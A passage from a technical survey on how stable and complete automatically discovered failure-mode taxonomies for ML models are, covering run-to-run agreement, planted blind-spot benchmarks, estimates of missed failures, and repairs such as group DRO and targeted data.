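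The assignments in this example are nearly the same, although no name appears twice. This is common, since even people who look at the same group often describe it differently. Sometimes the names match but the assignments differ. Suppose two runs both sort 10 errors into "reasoning error" and "factual error", five in each, but the second run swaps one error from each category. The index is then only 0.28.

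The index requires both runs to sort the same errors. If the runs used different samples, one can apply both taxonomies to a common set. Some clustering algorithms leave errors ungrouped, and the index's value depends on whether those errors are included.

### Overlap of category lists

The simplest measure of overlap between two lists is the number of categories they share divided by the number of distinct categories across both. If lists of 10 and 12 categories have 7 in common, there are 10 + 12 − 7 = 15 distinct categories, and the overlap is 7/15 = 47%. Some studies use the Dice overlap instead, which is 2 × 7/(10 + 12) = 64% for the same lists.

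Someone has to decide which category names match. "Snow" and "winter weather" may be the same category, or "winter weather" may also include ice and fog. The overlap would be 29% if a strict reader accepted only 5 matches and 69% if a more generous reader accepted 9.

Comparing embeddings of the names doesn't remove the need for this judgment. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions for ErrorMap's judge, its label for one error changed from "missing temporal specification for midnight setting" to "missing explicit time reference". The embeddings of these two labels had a cosine similarity of 0.21, although the labels differ only in how specific they are.

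### Running the same method again

In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) measured how much repeated runs differ. They used customer feedback rather than model errors, but the task is similar because a language model reads many short texts and names the main themes. They gave eight models 100 records and asked three questions ten times each, including one about the top five reasons for giving feedback.

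Their measure, "theme churn", is 1 minus the Dice overlap of two runs. It ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For two lists of five themes, 0.62 means about two matches and 0.88 means less than one. Claude Opus 4.8 still had a churn of 0.77 on 1,000 records when the prompt demanded fixed labels and clear boundaries. Even when a theme appeared in two of these runs, its count differed by 24% on average, so the share of errors a category covers could be just as unstable.

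Part of the churn probably comes from the short lists, because themes that are almost equally common can swap places at the cut-off. Churn also depends on the matching rule. Bagal and colleagues treated two themes as the same if their names had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82, which gave a churn of 0.55 in a second test of Fable. On the same runs, a threshold of 0.76 gave a churn of 0.36, and a threshold of 0.90 gave 0.81.

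Comparing each run with a reference taxonomy does not measure whether the runs agree with each other. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) repeated the generation of software-engineering taxonomies five times and compared the results with taxonomies made by people. In such a comparison, two runs can be equally close to the human taxonomy and still differ from each other. For example, if the human taxonomy has ten categories, one run could match the first five and another the last five.

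### A different sample of errors

When samples are small, a method will find a rare category in some samples and miss it in others. Suppose a failure mode accounts for 1% of a model's errors, and a method needs five examples to form a category. A random sample of 300 errors will contain enough examples only about 18% of the time, compared with 97% for a sample of 1,000.

The categories also depend on which dataset the errors come from. MultiMon found failures involving time in the COCO captions but not in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, and it found failures involving the number of people or objects only in SNLI. Both lists describe the same CLIP text encoder, so they complement each other.

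### A different describing model

Kim and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text with five captioning models and compared a selection of the keywords for blond people, waterbirds and landbirds.

| Keyword | Captioning models that found it |
|---|---|
| Man, forest, bamboo, beach | All five |
| Boat | BLIP, CoCa, BLIP-2, LLaVA |
| Ocean | BLIP, CoCa, BLIP-2 |
| Woods | ClipCap, BLIP-2 |
| Rainforest, lake | ClipCap |

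On these nine keywords, the overlap between ClipCap and BLIP is only 4/9 (44%). But "forest", "woods" and "rainforest" all describe waterbirds on land, and "beach", "ocean", "boat" and "lake" all suggest landbirds near water. The keywords from all five models indicate the same failure modes. This was an easy test, however, because these failure modes are so pronounced.

Kim and colleagues also tried four models for scoring the keywords. All four ranked the keywords for each class in the same order, but their scores were on different scales. For blond people, "player" scored 0.35 with CLIP and 2.67 with BLIP-2. The researchers used a cut-off of 1 when they applied the keywords, which would exclude "player" with CLIP but include it with BLIP-2, so the list of keywords can change with the scoring model even if the ranking stays the same.

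In MultiMon, a language model names the categories after reading pairs of captions. GPT-4 found 14 categories, Claude v1.3 found 11 and GPT-3.5 found 8. GPT-4's list includes every category on the other two, so it overlaps 79% with Claude's and 57% with GPT-3.5's. Claude and GPT-3.5 share only five categories, an overlap of 36% (5/14). Tong and colleagues asked each model three times and pooled the answers, so these figures don't show how much a single model varies from run to run.

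Some categories with the same name also have different descriptions. Under "homonyms", GPT-4 described words with several meanings, while Claude described metaphors and abstract language. GPT-4 then wrote new caption pairs from each description, and a pair counted as a success if its captions were similar enough in CLIP. The success rate was 1.2% for GPT-4's description and 47.9% for Claude's. Under "absence or presence", GPT-4 described missing objects and Claude described missing details. Without these two matches, the overlap between GPT-4 and Claude falls from 79% to 56% (9/16).

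### Several changes at once

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built ErrorAtlas with gpt-oss-120b from about 10% of the errors, then compared it by hand with two other taxonomies. They built the first with a reworded prompt and a new sample of 15% of the errors, and the second with a smaller model, Qwen-30B-Thinking, and a sample of 5%.

| | New prompt, larger sample | Smaller model, smaller sample |
|---|---|---|
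| ErrorAtlas categories found again | 15 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Share of ErrorAtlas's errors in the missing categories | 1.7% | 27% |

The first result is reassuring, because the two missing categories were rare. In the second, the missing categories include factual errors and irrelevant content, which are fairly common. The cause could be the model or the sample, since both changed. Neither comparison changed only the seed, so it's also unclear how much two lists would differ by chance.

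The matching was also generous. "Unit conversion error" counts as found again because the first comparison list has "incorrect data handling", and "naming or symbol error" because it has "data retrieval or lookup error". Several new categories could match the same old one. The new list has 23 categories, so with one-to-one matching the overlap would be 15/25 = 60%, or 13/27 = 48% without the two doubtful matches.

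### Different clustering settings

Huang and colleagues tested how much ProbeLLM's groups depend on the settings of its clustering algorithm. They kept the failures fixed and varied the minimum group size from 3 to 15, along with a parameter that controls how dense a group must be. For each pair of failures grouped together under at least one setting, they calculated the percentage of settings that kept the pair together. The average was between 55% and 82% for the four tested models.

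They conclude that the groups are robust, but 55% means that nearly half the settings separate a typical pair or leave one of its members ungrouped. The measure also doesn't correct for chance, so it would be 100% if every setting put all failures into one group. The test used the same failures throughout, so it can't show whether a second search would find similar ones.

### A new version of the model

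ProbeLLM found 16 groups of failures for GPT-3.5 and only 5 for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 also failed less often, with an average error rate of 29% compared with 75%. At 400 search steps per model, that is roughly 116 failures compared with 300, so the number of groups per 100 failures fell only from 5.3 to 4.3. In another test, Huang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B write the questions, and each time ProbeLLM found 10 groups for GPT-5.2. The lower error rate is a clear improvement, but the drop in the number of groups adds little evidence that GPT-5.2 is better.

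Bias-to-Text offers a more convincing example. Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one whose training focused on the worst-performing group. The keyword "man" disappeared for blond people, and the score of "seagull" for landbirds fell from 3.10 to 1.85. All five captioning models had found "man" for the ordinary classifier, so its disappearance probably reflects a real change. The loss of "rainforest", which only ClipCap had found, would be much weaker evidence of a change.

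### Keeping the list fixed

An engineer can keep the list of categories stable by building a taxonomy once and sorting all later errors into it. In the feedback study, giving Claude Opus 4.8 access to stored themes and assignments reduced churn from 0.77 to 0.10. The counts for matching themes were identical in every pair of runs. Bagal and colleagues caution that rebuilding the stored taxonomy could bring the instability back.

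ErrorAtlas is a fixed list of this kind for language models. Developers can use it to compare models without matching category names, but the judge's assignments may still vary. Suppose the judge finds 60 computation errors in the old version of a model, 49 when it analyzes the same answers again, and 50 in the new version. The drop from 60 to 50 is then no evidence that the model improved.

A fixed list also becomes outdated. Many of the models behind ErrorAtlas date from 2024, and newer ones may fail in ways its categories don't describe, such as losing track of a plan during a task that takes hours. A judge limited to the old list may put such failures under "missing required element", and nobody will notice that they are new. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues plan to update ErrorAtlas periodically. Sorting the same set of errors with both the old and new lists would keep earlier results comparable.

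### What to report with a taxonomy

Five runs that differ only in the seed are a reasonable minimum, because they show which categories come and go. A report on the taxonomy should then include:

- the number and source of the errors, and the models, prompts and settings used to sort them;
- the number of runs in which each category appeared;
- the overlap of the lists, with the rule for matching names and a few borderline matches;
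- the adjusted Rand index on a common set of errors, and how it treats ungrouped errors;
- the effect of changing the sample and the describing model, one at a time;
- for a comparison of two versions, how much repeated runs on the old version differ.

A category that appears in only two of five runs is still worth testing on new data. If the classifier fails on 30% of new snow scenes and 5% of other images, "snow" is a real failure mode that the method often misses.

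## Estimating which failures the taxonomy misses

Some failure modes don't turn up however often an engineer repeats the search. Counting them is hard because nobody has a full list of a real model's failure modes to compare the taxonomy with. Researchers can plant failures in a model and count how many a method finds, or estimate the number of missing ones from the overlap between several searches.

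### Two meanings of "complete"

Calling a taxonomy complete can mean either that every observed error fits one of its categories or that it contains every real failure mode of the model.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured the first kind of completeness for ErrorAtlas. A language model sorted 7,049 wrong answers into the taxonomy's categories, "other", or "hard to analyze". The list as a whole had an error coverage of 95.2%.

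This score doesn't measure the second kind of completeness. A taxonomy with the single category "error" would score 100%. If a medical chatbot regularly fails to mention that a drug is unsafe during pregnancy, ErrorAtlas would cover these mistakes under "missing required element", but a developer who reads that category name learns nothing about drugs or pregnancy. ErrorAtlas was also built from roughly the same 7,000 errors, so we should expect it to fit them well.

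Low error coverage doesn't prove that a taxonomy is missing a failure mode. If a classifier makes 500 errors, of which 200 come from three failure modes and 300 have nothing in common, a taxonomy of those three failure modes is complete even though it covers only 40% of the errors.

### Planting failures in a model

To measure the second kind, researchers need a model whose failure modes they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a dataset, a model and at least one labeled slice on which the model did badly. They planted the failures by making a subclass rare, linking a feature to the label, or giving part of a subclass the wrong labels.

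Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the settings, and earlier methods did so in at most 23%. The best method of 2022 therefore missed almost two thirds of the planted failures. The test was also lenient because it checked only the ten images that a method ranked as most typical of a group, so a group could pass even if it left out most of the planted slice.

A trained model may also have failures that nobody planted, and a method that finds one gets no credit. Konforti and colleagues planted two failures in a model that adds two handwritten digits, but CB-SLICE also found images in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. To address this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues added simulated models, whose errors outside the planted slice are random. The list of failures for these models is nearly complete, but their predictions don't come from a real network.

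### SpotCheck

SpotCheck, a test by Plumb and colleagues, uses real networks and still provides a nearly complete list of their failure modes. The network is trained to detect whether a simple drawing of colored shapes contains a square. To plant a blind spot, such as "pictures with a square and a circle", the researchers give all training images of that kind the wrong label. They then check that the network is right on almost none of the images in the blind spot and on about 99% of the others. The high accuracy outside the blind spot makes further failure modes unlikely.

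With a full list, one can measure both what a method misses and what it makes up:

$$\text{discovery rate}=\frac{\text{blind spots found}}{\text{all blind spots}}\qquad \text{false discovery rate}=\frac{\text{groups that match no blind spot}}{\text{groups returned}}$$

A group matches a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images belong to the blind spot. A blind spot counts as found if its matching groups together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's images. Suppose a network has two blind spots with 100 test images each, and a method returns three groups in this order.

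| Group | Images | From blind spot 1 | From blind spot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 13 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 42 | 0 |

Groups B and C match the first blind spot and together contain 87 of its images, so the method has found it. Group A mixes both blind spots with other images and matches neither. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3. If A had come last, the false discovery rate would have been zero, because SpotCheck counts groups only up to the point where the discovery rate stops rising. An engineer who reads the whole list may therefore find a larger share of useless groups than the published rate.

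Plumb and colleagues tested four methods on 100 networks with one to three blind spots each. They then repeated the test with COCO photographs. The network had to detect animals, and its blind spots were subjects such as "zebras" or "elephants with people".

| Method | Discovery rate, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
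| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The results were much worse on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues had lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%. They couldn't calculate a false discovery rate for photographs, because a group that matches no planted blind spot may still be a real blind spot. Planting blind spots was also less reliable. In 25 of 90 cases, the network didn't learn all of them, and the researchers left those cases out.

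Every method found a smaller share of the blind spots when a network had two or three instead of one, and the false discovery rate rose. On photographs, Domino beat PlaneSpot when there was a single broad blind spot, but PlaneSpot did better when there were several. So a test with one planted failure per model can favor the wrong method. It is also likely to overestimate how well a method will work on a real network, which may well have more than three failure modes.

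### Why the scores may not carry over

Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted blind spots resemble natural ones. One difference is that networks in SpotCheck fail on nearly every image in a planted blind spot, whereas a natural failure mode may raise the error rate from 5% to 30%. The natural failure should be harder to notice because the network still classifies most images in the slice correctly.

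Scores on well-known biases vary just as much. In the comparison in *GH-ESD*, the ten images that Domino ranked as most typical all came from the planted slice on Waterbirds, and nine of ten did on CelebA. The share was 24% to 27% on NICO++, a photograph collection that lets researchers link objects to particular contexts. Domino also scored 53% on Waterbirds with an ordinary network when Konforti and colleagues drew the validation images from the training set, in which the weak groups are rare. The two studies may differ in other ways, but a perfect score on Waterbirds depends on the setup.

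Methods that use a language model to generate hypotheses have another advantage on famous datasets. The model's training data may include descriptions of Waterbirds, and the model may suggest the background for that reason. This wouldn't help with a hospital's unpublished X-rays.

For language models, *EvalTree* (2025) simulates the results instead of training a model to fail. The researchers wrote 10 weaknesses by hand for two question sets, MATH and WildChat10K, and generated artificial results that reflected them. They compared the questions covered by each method's list with those covered by the planted weaknesses. EvalTree's method did better than two others at most list lengths from 1 to 20. As in SpotCheck, the test contains only weaknesses that the researchers could name in advance.

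*GH-ESD* builds its benchmark, GESD, from real errors on more than 12,000 images. The errors come from four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. Experts defined 21 failure modes for detectors and another 21 for segmentation, and the annotation took 1,500 hours.

The researchers replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers wherever an object didn't belong to one of the experts' 42 failure modes. This gives every method the same target, but it also removes any real failure mode that the experts overlooked. *GH-ESD*'s 90% recall on the detection part is therefore a share of the experts' list, not of all the detectors' failure modes. The researchers note that recall also depends on how one matches the lists, since a method may split a failure mode or merge two.

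### Is splitting a failure mode a mistake?

In research on clustering, "completeness" means, more narrowly, that all members of a true group end up in the same cluster. If the planted failure is "blond men" and a method returns one group of young blond men and another of blond men with rosy cheeks, the method has made a mistake by that measure.

Konforti and colleagues disagree and prefer to measure homogeneity, the share of a group's images that come from a single planted failure, because a broad failure can hide several distinct ones that need different repairs. If the network fails on the two kinds of blond men for different reasons, putting them in one large group would hide that difference.

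However, scoring homogeneity alone can give a high score to a method that finds very few of the failures. If the network misclassifies 100 blond men and a method returns a group of ten, all of them young, the group is perfectly homogeneous even if the other 90 appear in no group. SpotCheck avoids both problems by letting several groups cover a blind spot together. For example, "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" together cover "zebras", but either one alone would suggest too narrow a conclusion. This seems the better rule for measuring what a taxonomy misses.

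The level of detail also determines how many failure modes there are to find. The 247,000 error slices in *FailureAtlas*, for example, would make a far shorter list if grouped by type of attribute. A claim that a taxonomy contains 80% of a model's failure modes therefore makes sense only for a stated level of detail.

### Recovering failures known from labels

One can also use a dataset's existing labels instead of planting failures. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) did this with 4,900 school math problems, each labeled with the skill it requires, and with the math and health questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test labeled by subject. A skill or subject counted as a known failure pattern if the model got at least a third of the questions with that label wrong.

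The researchers then hid the labels and tried to recover the patterns. In direct prompting, GPT-4o read all the questions that had been answered incorrectly and described what they had in common. IntegrAI and Mapper clustered the embeddings of the questions, and a language model then described each cluster. For every known pattern, a judge model rated the best-matching description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The table shows the average rating.

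| Tested model and questions | Known patterns | Direct prompting | IntegrAI | Mapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school math | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school math | 5 | 3.67 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, school math | 7 | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, school math | 4 | 3.92 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, school math | 7 | 3.66 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU math | 5 | 4.47 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
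| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Stringham and colleagues call this measure recall, but it doesn't measure how many patterns each method found. The two health patterns average 3.50 with direct prompting, which could mean ratings of 4 and 3 or of 5 and 2. The researchers say a description rated 4 is usually detailed enough to be useful, one rated 3 often leaves out something important, and one rated 2 is too far off. Most of the averages are between 3 and 4, so the methods typically came close to the known patterns without quite describing them.

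Direct prompting usually did better than IntegrAI, whose best result, 3.25, came from a version that also used the tested model's written reasoning. Prompting doesn't always beat clustering, since Mapper had the highest score in the table. Mapper's score is less impressive than it looks, however, because all five MMLU math subjects counted as failure patterns, so a method could do well by listing the subjects in the data.

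More patterns led to lower scores in SpotCheck, but not here. For GPT-4o, there was only one pattern to find, and both methods' descriptions matched it only moderately. But there are only seven cases, and a rating of descriptions measures something different from the share of images found. The experiment also gives no credit for finding real failures that cut across the labels, such as failures on long questions or questions with negations.

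### Persian cats in the snow

Real omissions are hard to document, because someone has to find the missed failure in another way. Wiles and colleagues report one from their own system, which uses captions and generated images. The system had found that the classifier fails on 0.64% of images of Persian cats with a green background. The researchers then wrote their own prompt, with the cat walking in the snow, and the classifier failed on 8.15% of those images, almost 13 times the rate for the automatic description.

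The system had started with about 9.1 million images of Persian cats and collected the 20 that the classifier mistook for snow leopards. Even with that many images, it could miss a weakness this severe, because the generator rarely draws a Persian cat in the snow unless the prompt asks for it. Suppose it did so once in 1,000 images. At the measured rate of 0.016%, the classifier would mistake only one or two of the cats in those 9,100 snow scenes for snow leopards. Snow would then appear in one or two of the 20 captions and look like a coincidence.

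Under the same assumption, snow scenes would account for about 740 of the classifier's roughly 10,000 failures of any kind. A search through all the failures might therefore have revealed the snow pattern, but a search for a single rare mistake had little chance of doing so.

This is one example, so it can't show how often automatic searches miss severe failures. In addition, a generator made the snow images and may have drawn some of the cats badly. Still, one guess was enough to find a much worse failure than the automatic search found. Wiles and colleagues point out that their method can show that failures exist but can't prove that there are no others.

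### Estimating the number still missing

When nobody knows a model's failures in advance, the overlap between two searches can roughly indicate how many remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many in a second catch have a mark. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites a review of ten years of research on using capture–recapture in software inspections.

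As a made-up example, suppose one method finds 20 failure modes of a classifier, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first method found 10 of the second method's 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all failure modes, there must be 30:

$$N\approx\frac{n_1\times n_2}{m}=\frac{20\times 15}{10}=30$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared entries. Together, the lists contain 25 different failure modes, so about five are missing. With lists this short, the estimate is very uncertain, and a total of 25 or 36 would also be plausible.

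The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, which is rarely true. If the classifier has another 30 failure modes that neither method can detect, the lists don't change and the estimate is still 30, although the true number is 60. Failures that are easy to find also make the estimate too low, since they tend to be on both lists.

MultiMon shows that this estimate can be misleading. All 11 of Claude's categories were among GPT-4's 14, so the formula gives 14 × 11/11 = 14, which implies that no categories are missing. But both language models were given only the most extreme caption pairs, so neither could identify a failure that those pairs didn't show.

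The estimate can also be too high. In *GH-ESD*, the hypotheses from general knowledge and those from the data overlap by only 14%. The two sources are meant to complement each other, so the small overlap doesn't imply that many failures remain undiscovered. False entries also raise the estimate, because two methods seldom make the same false discovery. The estimate also depends on how names are matched. In the example, 8 matches instead of 10 would raise it to 37.5, and 12 would lower it to 25.

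A single search can provide an estimate too, based on the categories that appear only once or twice. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses two formulas for this purpose:

$$P(\text{next one is new})\approx\frac{f_1}{n}\qquad N\approx S+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

Here n is the number of observations, S is the number of different kinds observed, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. Suppose 300 errors fall into 25 kinds, of which six appear once and four appear twice. The chance that the next error is of a new kind is then about 6/300 = 2%, and the estimated total number of kinds is 25 + 30/10 = 28. Both figures apply only to errors from the same source, not to errors on other types of input.

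An engineer can also check whether the list is still growing by building it from 500 errors, then 1,000, then 2,000. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of named failure modes grows at most logarithmically. If each doubling of the sample adds three categories, new ones keep appearing but take more and more errors to find. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested this by counting the modes found in samples of different sizes. Such a test needs a method that doesn't limit the number of categories. ErrorMap allows at most 25, so its list would stop growing there even if larger samples contained more failure modes.

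### Where the omissions come from

Since two searches that share a limitation tend to miss the same failures, it helps to know the main sources of omission.

| Source | What the search misses | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Failures on inputs that the dataset doesn't contain | Data from another source, or generated test cases |
| Embedding | Failures whose examples don't lie close together | A second search with a different embedding |
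| Vocabulary | Failures that the available tags or captions can't express | Whole sentences, and a person who looks at the unexplained errors |
| Rarity | Failures with too few examples to form a group | More examples of suspected failures |

SpotCheck offers evidence for two of these. All four methods were less likely to find blind spots that depended on the square's position, and the two that used another model's representation, Barlow and Domino, were more sensitive to the kind of feature involved. Every method except Spotlight also found fewer of the narrow blind spots, which had fewer images. The bicycle partly hidden by a person is an example of a vocabulary gap in methods that use only separate tags.

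If a dataset has no examples of a failure, a different embedding or a richer vocabulary won't help find it. An engineer who has tested a driving system only on summer scenes should therefore list winter as untested, even if the taxonomy appears complete by every estimate.

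## Using the categories to repair a model or guide its users

A confirmed category, such as a classifier's poor performance on snow scenes, can help an engineer change the model, its data or the way people use it.

| Use | What the engineer does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Collect or generate data | Adds snow scenes to the training set | A source of correctly labeled snow scenes |
| Reweight training | Gives existing snow scenes more weight | Enough snow scenes in the training set |
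| Change the prompt | Mentions snow in the text that describes a class | A model that works with text, such as CLIP |
| Correct labels | Checks the labels of apparent errors | Someone who knows the right answers |
| Restrict use | Sends snow scenes to a person | A way to recognize snow before relying on the model |
| Warn users | Tells people not to trust the model in snow | Users who notice the snow and have an alternative |

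Restricting a model's use is often the easiest option. In the earlier example, where 200 of the 10,000 images were snow scenes, sending those scenes to a person diverts 2% of the images and avoids 12% of the classifier's errors. Retraining could remove the errors permanently, but it depends more on knowing their cause.

### Training against the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, so a small group has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds and CelebA, instead minimizes the loss of whichever group the network handles worst:

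$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, g is a group with n_g training images, and ℓ is the loss on image x_i with label y_i. Two made-up networks show how the two goals differ.

| | Loss on 950 common images | Loss on 50 rare images | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
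| Network B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training prefers network A, and group DRO prefers network B. The price of network B is a higher loss on the common images.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it multiplies the weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's current loss and η is a small constant, and then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. With η = 0.01 and network A's losses, the rare group's weight grows by about 1.9% per step relative to the common group's. If the two weights start equal and the losses don't change, the rare group's weight is 6.7 times the common group's after 100 steps.

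Group DRO has little effect on a network that fits all its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with strong regularization, which keeps the network from fitting the training data too closely. The method also needs a group label for every training image, and a taxonomy can help supply these labels.

### Retraining with keywords

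Kim and colleagues used the keywords from Bias-to-Text to produce these group labels. They put keywords with a CLIP score above 1 into prompts such as "a photo of a bird in the forest" and used CLIP to assign each image to the closest prompt. They then trained a new network with group DRO on the resulting groups. The table compares the results with those of other methods.

| Training method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
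|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| GEORGE | 54.9% | 94.6% | 76.2% | 95.7% |
| JTT | 81.5% | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
| CNC | 88.8% | 89.9% | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Group DRO with keywords | 90.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO with true group labels | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

Keywords worked about as well as the true group labels. The small lead over the true labels is within the variation between runs.

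We can look at methods that don't use names to find out how much the names contributed. JTT trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the images the first one got wrong. CNC also starts from a first network's predictions, but it trains the new network to give similar embeddings to images of the same class that the first network classified differently.

CNC improved worst-group accuracy by 41.1 points on CelebA and 25.9 on Waterbirds, compared with 42.7 and 28.1 for the keywords. Most of the improvement is therefore possible without naming anything. The remaining 1.6 and 2.2 points may not come from the names either, because CNC also uses a different training procedure, and Kim and colleagues copied its results from the paper that introduced it.

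The keywords' advantage was clearer in average accuracy on CelebA, which fell by 1.7 points, compared with 5.0 for CNC. GEORGE, which trains to reduce the loss on the worst of its unnamed clusters, did much worse on the weakest group. This suggests that the quality of the groups matters a lot. Words are one way to get good groups, but the training algorithm uses only the group labels.

Each dataset also has one strong bias that researchers already knew about. A real taxonomy may contain dozens of overlapping categories, some with only 30 images. The worst group's loss would then be a noisy target, and it's unclear whether keywords would still work as well as true labels.

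### Changing the prompt

CLIP can classify images without further training. It compares each image with a text for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird". Kim and colleagues added keywords to these texts and averaged the resulting text embeddings for each class.

| Words added to the prompt | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 50.3% |
| Plain group names, such as "water" | 76.7% | 53.7% |
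| Keywords with positive scores, such as "ocean" | 80.0% | 61.7% |
| Keywords with negative scores, such as "bird" | 72.9% | 45.4% |

The negative keywords, which serve as a control, lowered the worst group's accuracy, so the improvement doesn't come from longer prompts alone. The plain group names are a better comparison because they describe the same bias in less specific words. On Waterbirds, they raised the worst group's accuracy by 3.4 points, while the keywords raised it by 11.4. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the plain names, at 78.0% compared with 76.9%. With the keywords, CLIP still misclassified 38% of the worst group.

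### Adding images where the model is weak

More training data usually helps even without careful selection, so a repair that adds selected images needs to be compared with one that adds the same number of random images. *HiBug2* reports this comparison for three tasks. The researchers found error slices on a validation set, picked images matching the worst slices from a separate pool, and measured performance on a third set. The scores are averages over five runs, using the standard accuracy or precision measure for each task.

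| Task | Extra images | Before | Random images | Chosen by HiBug | Chosen by HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling bears apart | 500 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 83.9 |
| Estimating body poses | 1,240 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 500 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 68.3 |

For bears, random images gave 3.7 points of the 5.9-point improvement. Without that comparison, the categories would have appeared to account for all of it. The advantage over random images was 2.2 points for bears, 1.0 for poses and 2.8 for cars and pedestrians.

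Four different car and pedestrian detectors shared 86% of their weakest slices on average, whereas three bear classifiers shared only 31%. *HiBug2* attributes the detectors' failures mainly to the difficulty of the task, for instance when something hides part of the object. Somewhat surprisingly, well-chosen images helped most on this task, so at least some of these difficult cases seem learnable.

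An engineer could also choose images without categories, for example those on which the network is least confident. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* tests this alternative on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. The researchers removed most of the training images for one subclass in every class, such as beavers in "aquatic mammals". They then compared adding the same number of new images chosen by the failure direction, by low confidence or at random. Choosing images by the failure direction improved accuracy on the rare subclasses the most, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

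This is good evidence for looking at what errors have in common, but not for naming it. A failure direction gives every image a score, so an engineer can pick the highest-scoring images without a caption.

A failure category needs a name before anyone can generate images of it from text. In another experiment, the same researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images per class from a caption describing a weakness, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass". They added these images to the training data and retrained the network's last layer. On real photographs that matched the captions, this helped more than adding images from generic captions such as "a photo of a cat". Images from captions of easy cases, such as "a photo of a cat inside", had no such advantage over generic ones on the photographs that matched them. The extra images therefore helped because they addressed a weakness,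 not just because they resembled the test images.

The network in this experiment had trained on only a fifth of the dataset, so it had more room to improve than one trained on all of it. CLIP also chose the matching photographs, so the measured improvement applies to images that CLIP classifies as a white cat on grass.

*GH-ESD* reports using the category "bicycle partially occluded by a person" to repair an object detector. The researchers scored bicycles in the training data by how well they fit this description, then used a version of group DRO to emphasize the likely failures. The resulting detector did better on bicycles than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way on all training images with bicycles. But the two detectors also differed in training method, so the category may not explain the improvement. A detector trained with extra weight on any bicycle it had missed would be a better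 comparison.

*GH-ESD*'s test on image classifiers separates these effects more clearly, because it pairs each of several slice discovery methods with the same repair procedure. In that test, *GH-ESD* did as well as or better than Domino and FACTS, another method that groups images before naming the groups.

### Correcting the labels first

If a category's labels are wrong, giving the category more weight in training makes the model worse. For example, a network that recognizes the bees labeled "fly" in ImageNet will have a high loss on them, so group DRO will keep increasing their group's weight until the network learns the wrong label.

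Wang and colleagues used InfEmbed to find possible labeling problems. Their results show where a repair might start, but they didn't retrain a model to test whether it would work. One group they found contained 139 news stories, nearly all labeled "science/technology", from a test of a classifier that sorts stories by topic. The classifier called nearly all of them "business", including one about Intel's higher profits. It got only 3% of the group right, so these stories account for about 135 of its 475 errors. If all the disputed labels were wrong, correcting them would remove 28% of the errors without any change to the classifier.

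But the group also included a story about Google's new desktop search tool, for which "science/technology" seems right. Relabeling the whole group to match the classifier's answers would raise the measured accuracy but hide real errors, so someone has to read the stories first.

The fault can also lie in the list of classes. In ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found two classes for the same object, a maillot, and photographs of sunglasses with labels such as "lipstick" or "bib". More photographs of maillots can't teach a network to separate two classes with the same meaning, so the fix is to merge the classes or accept either answer when scoring.

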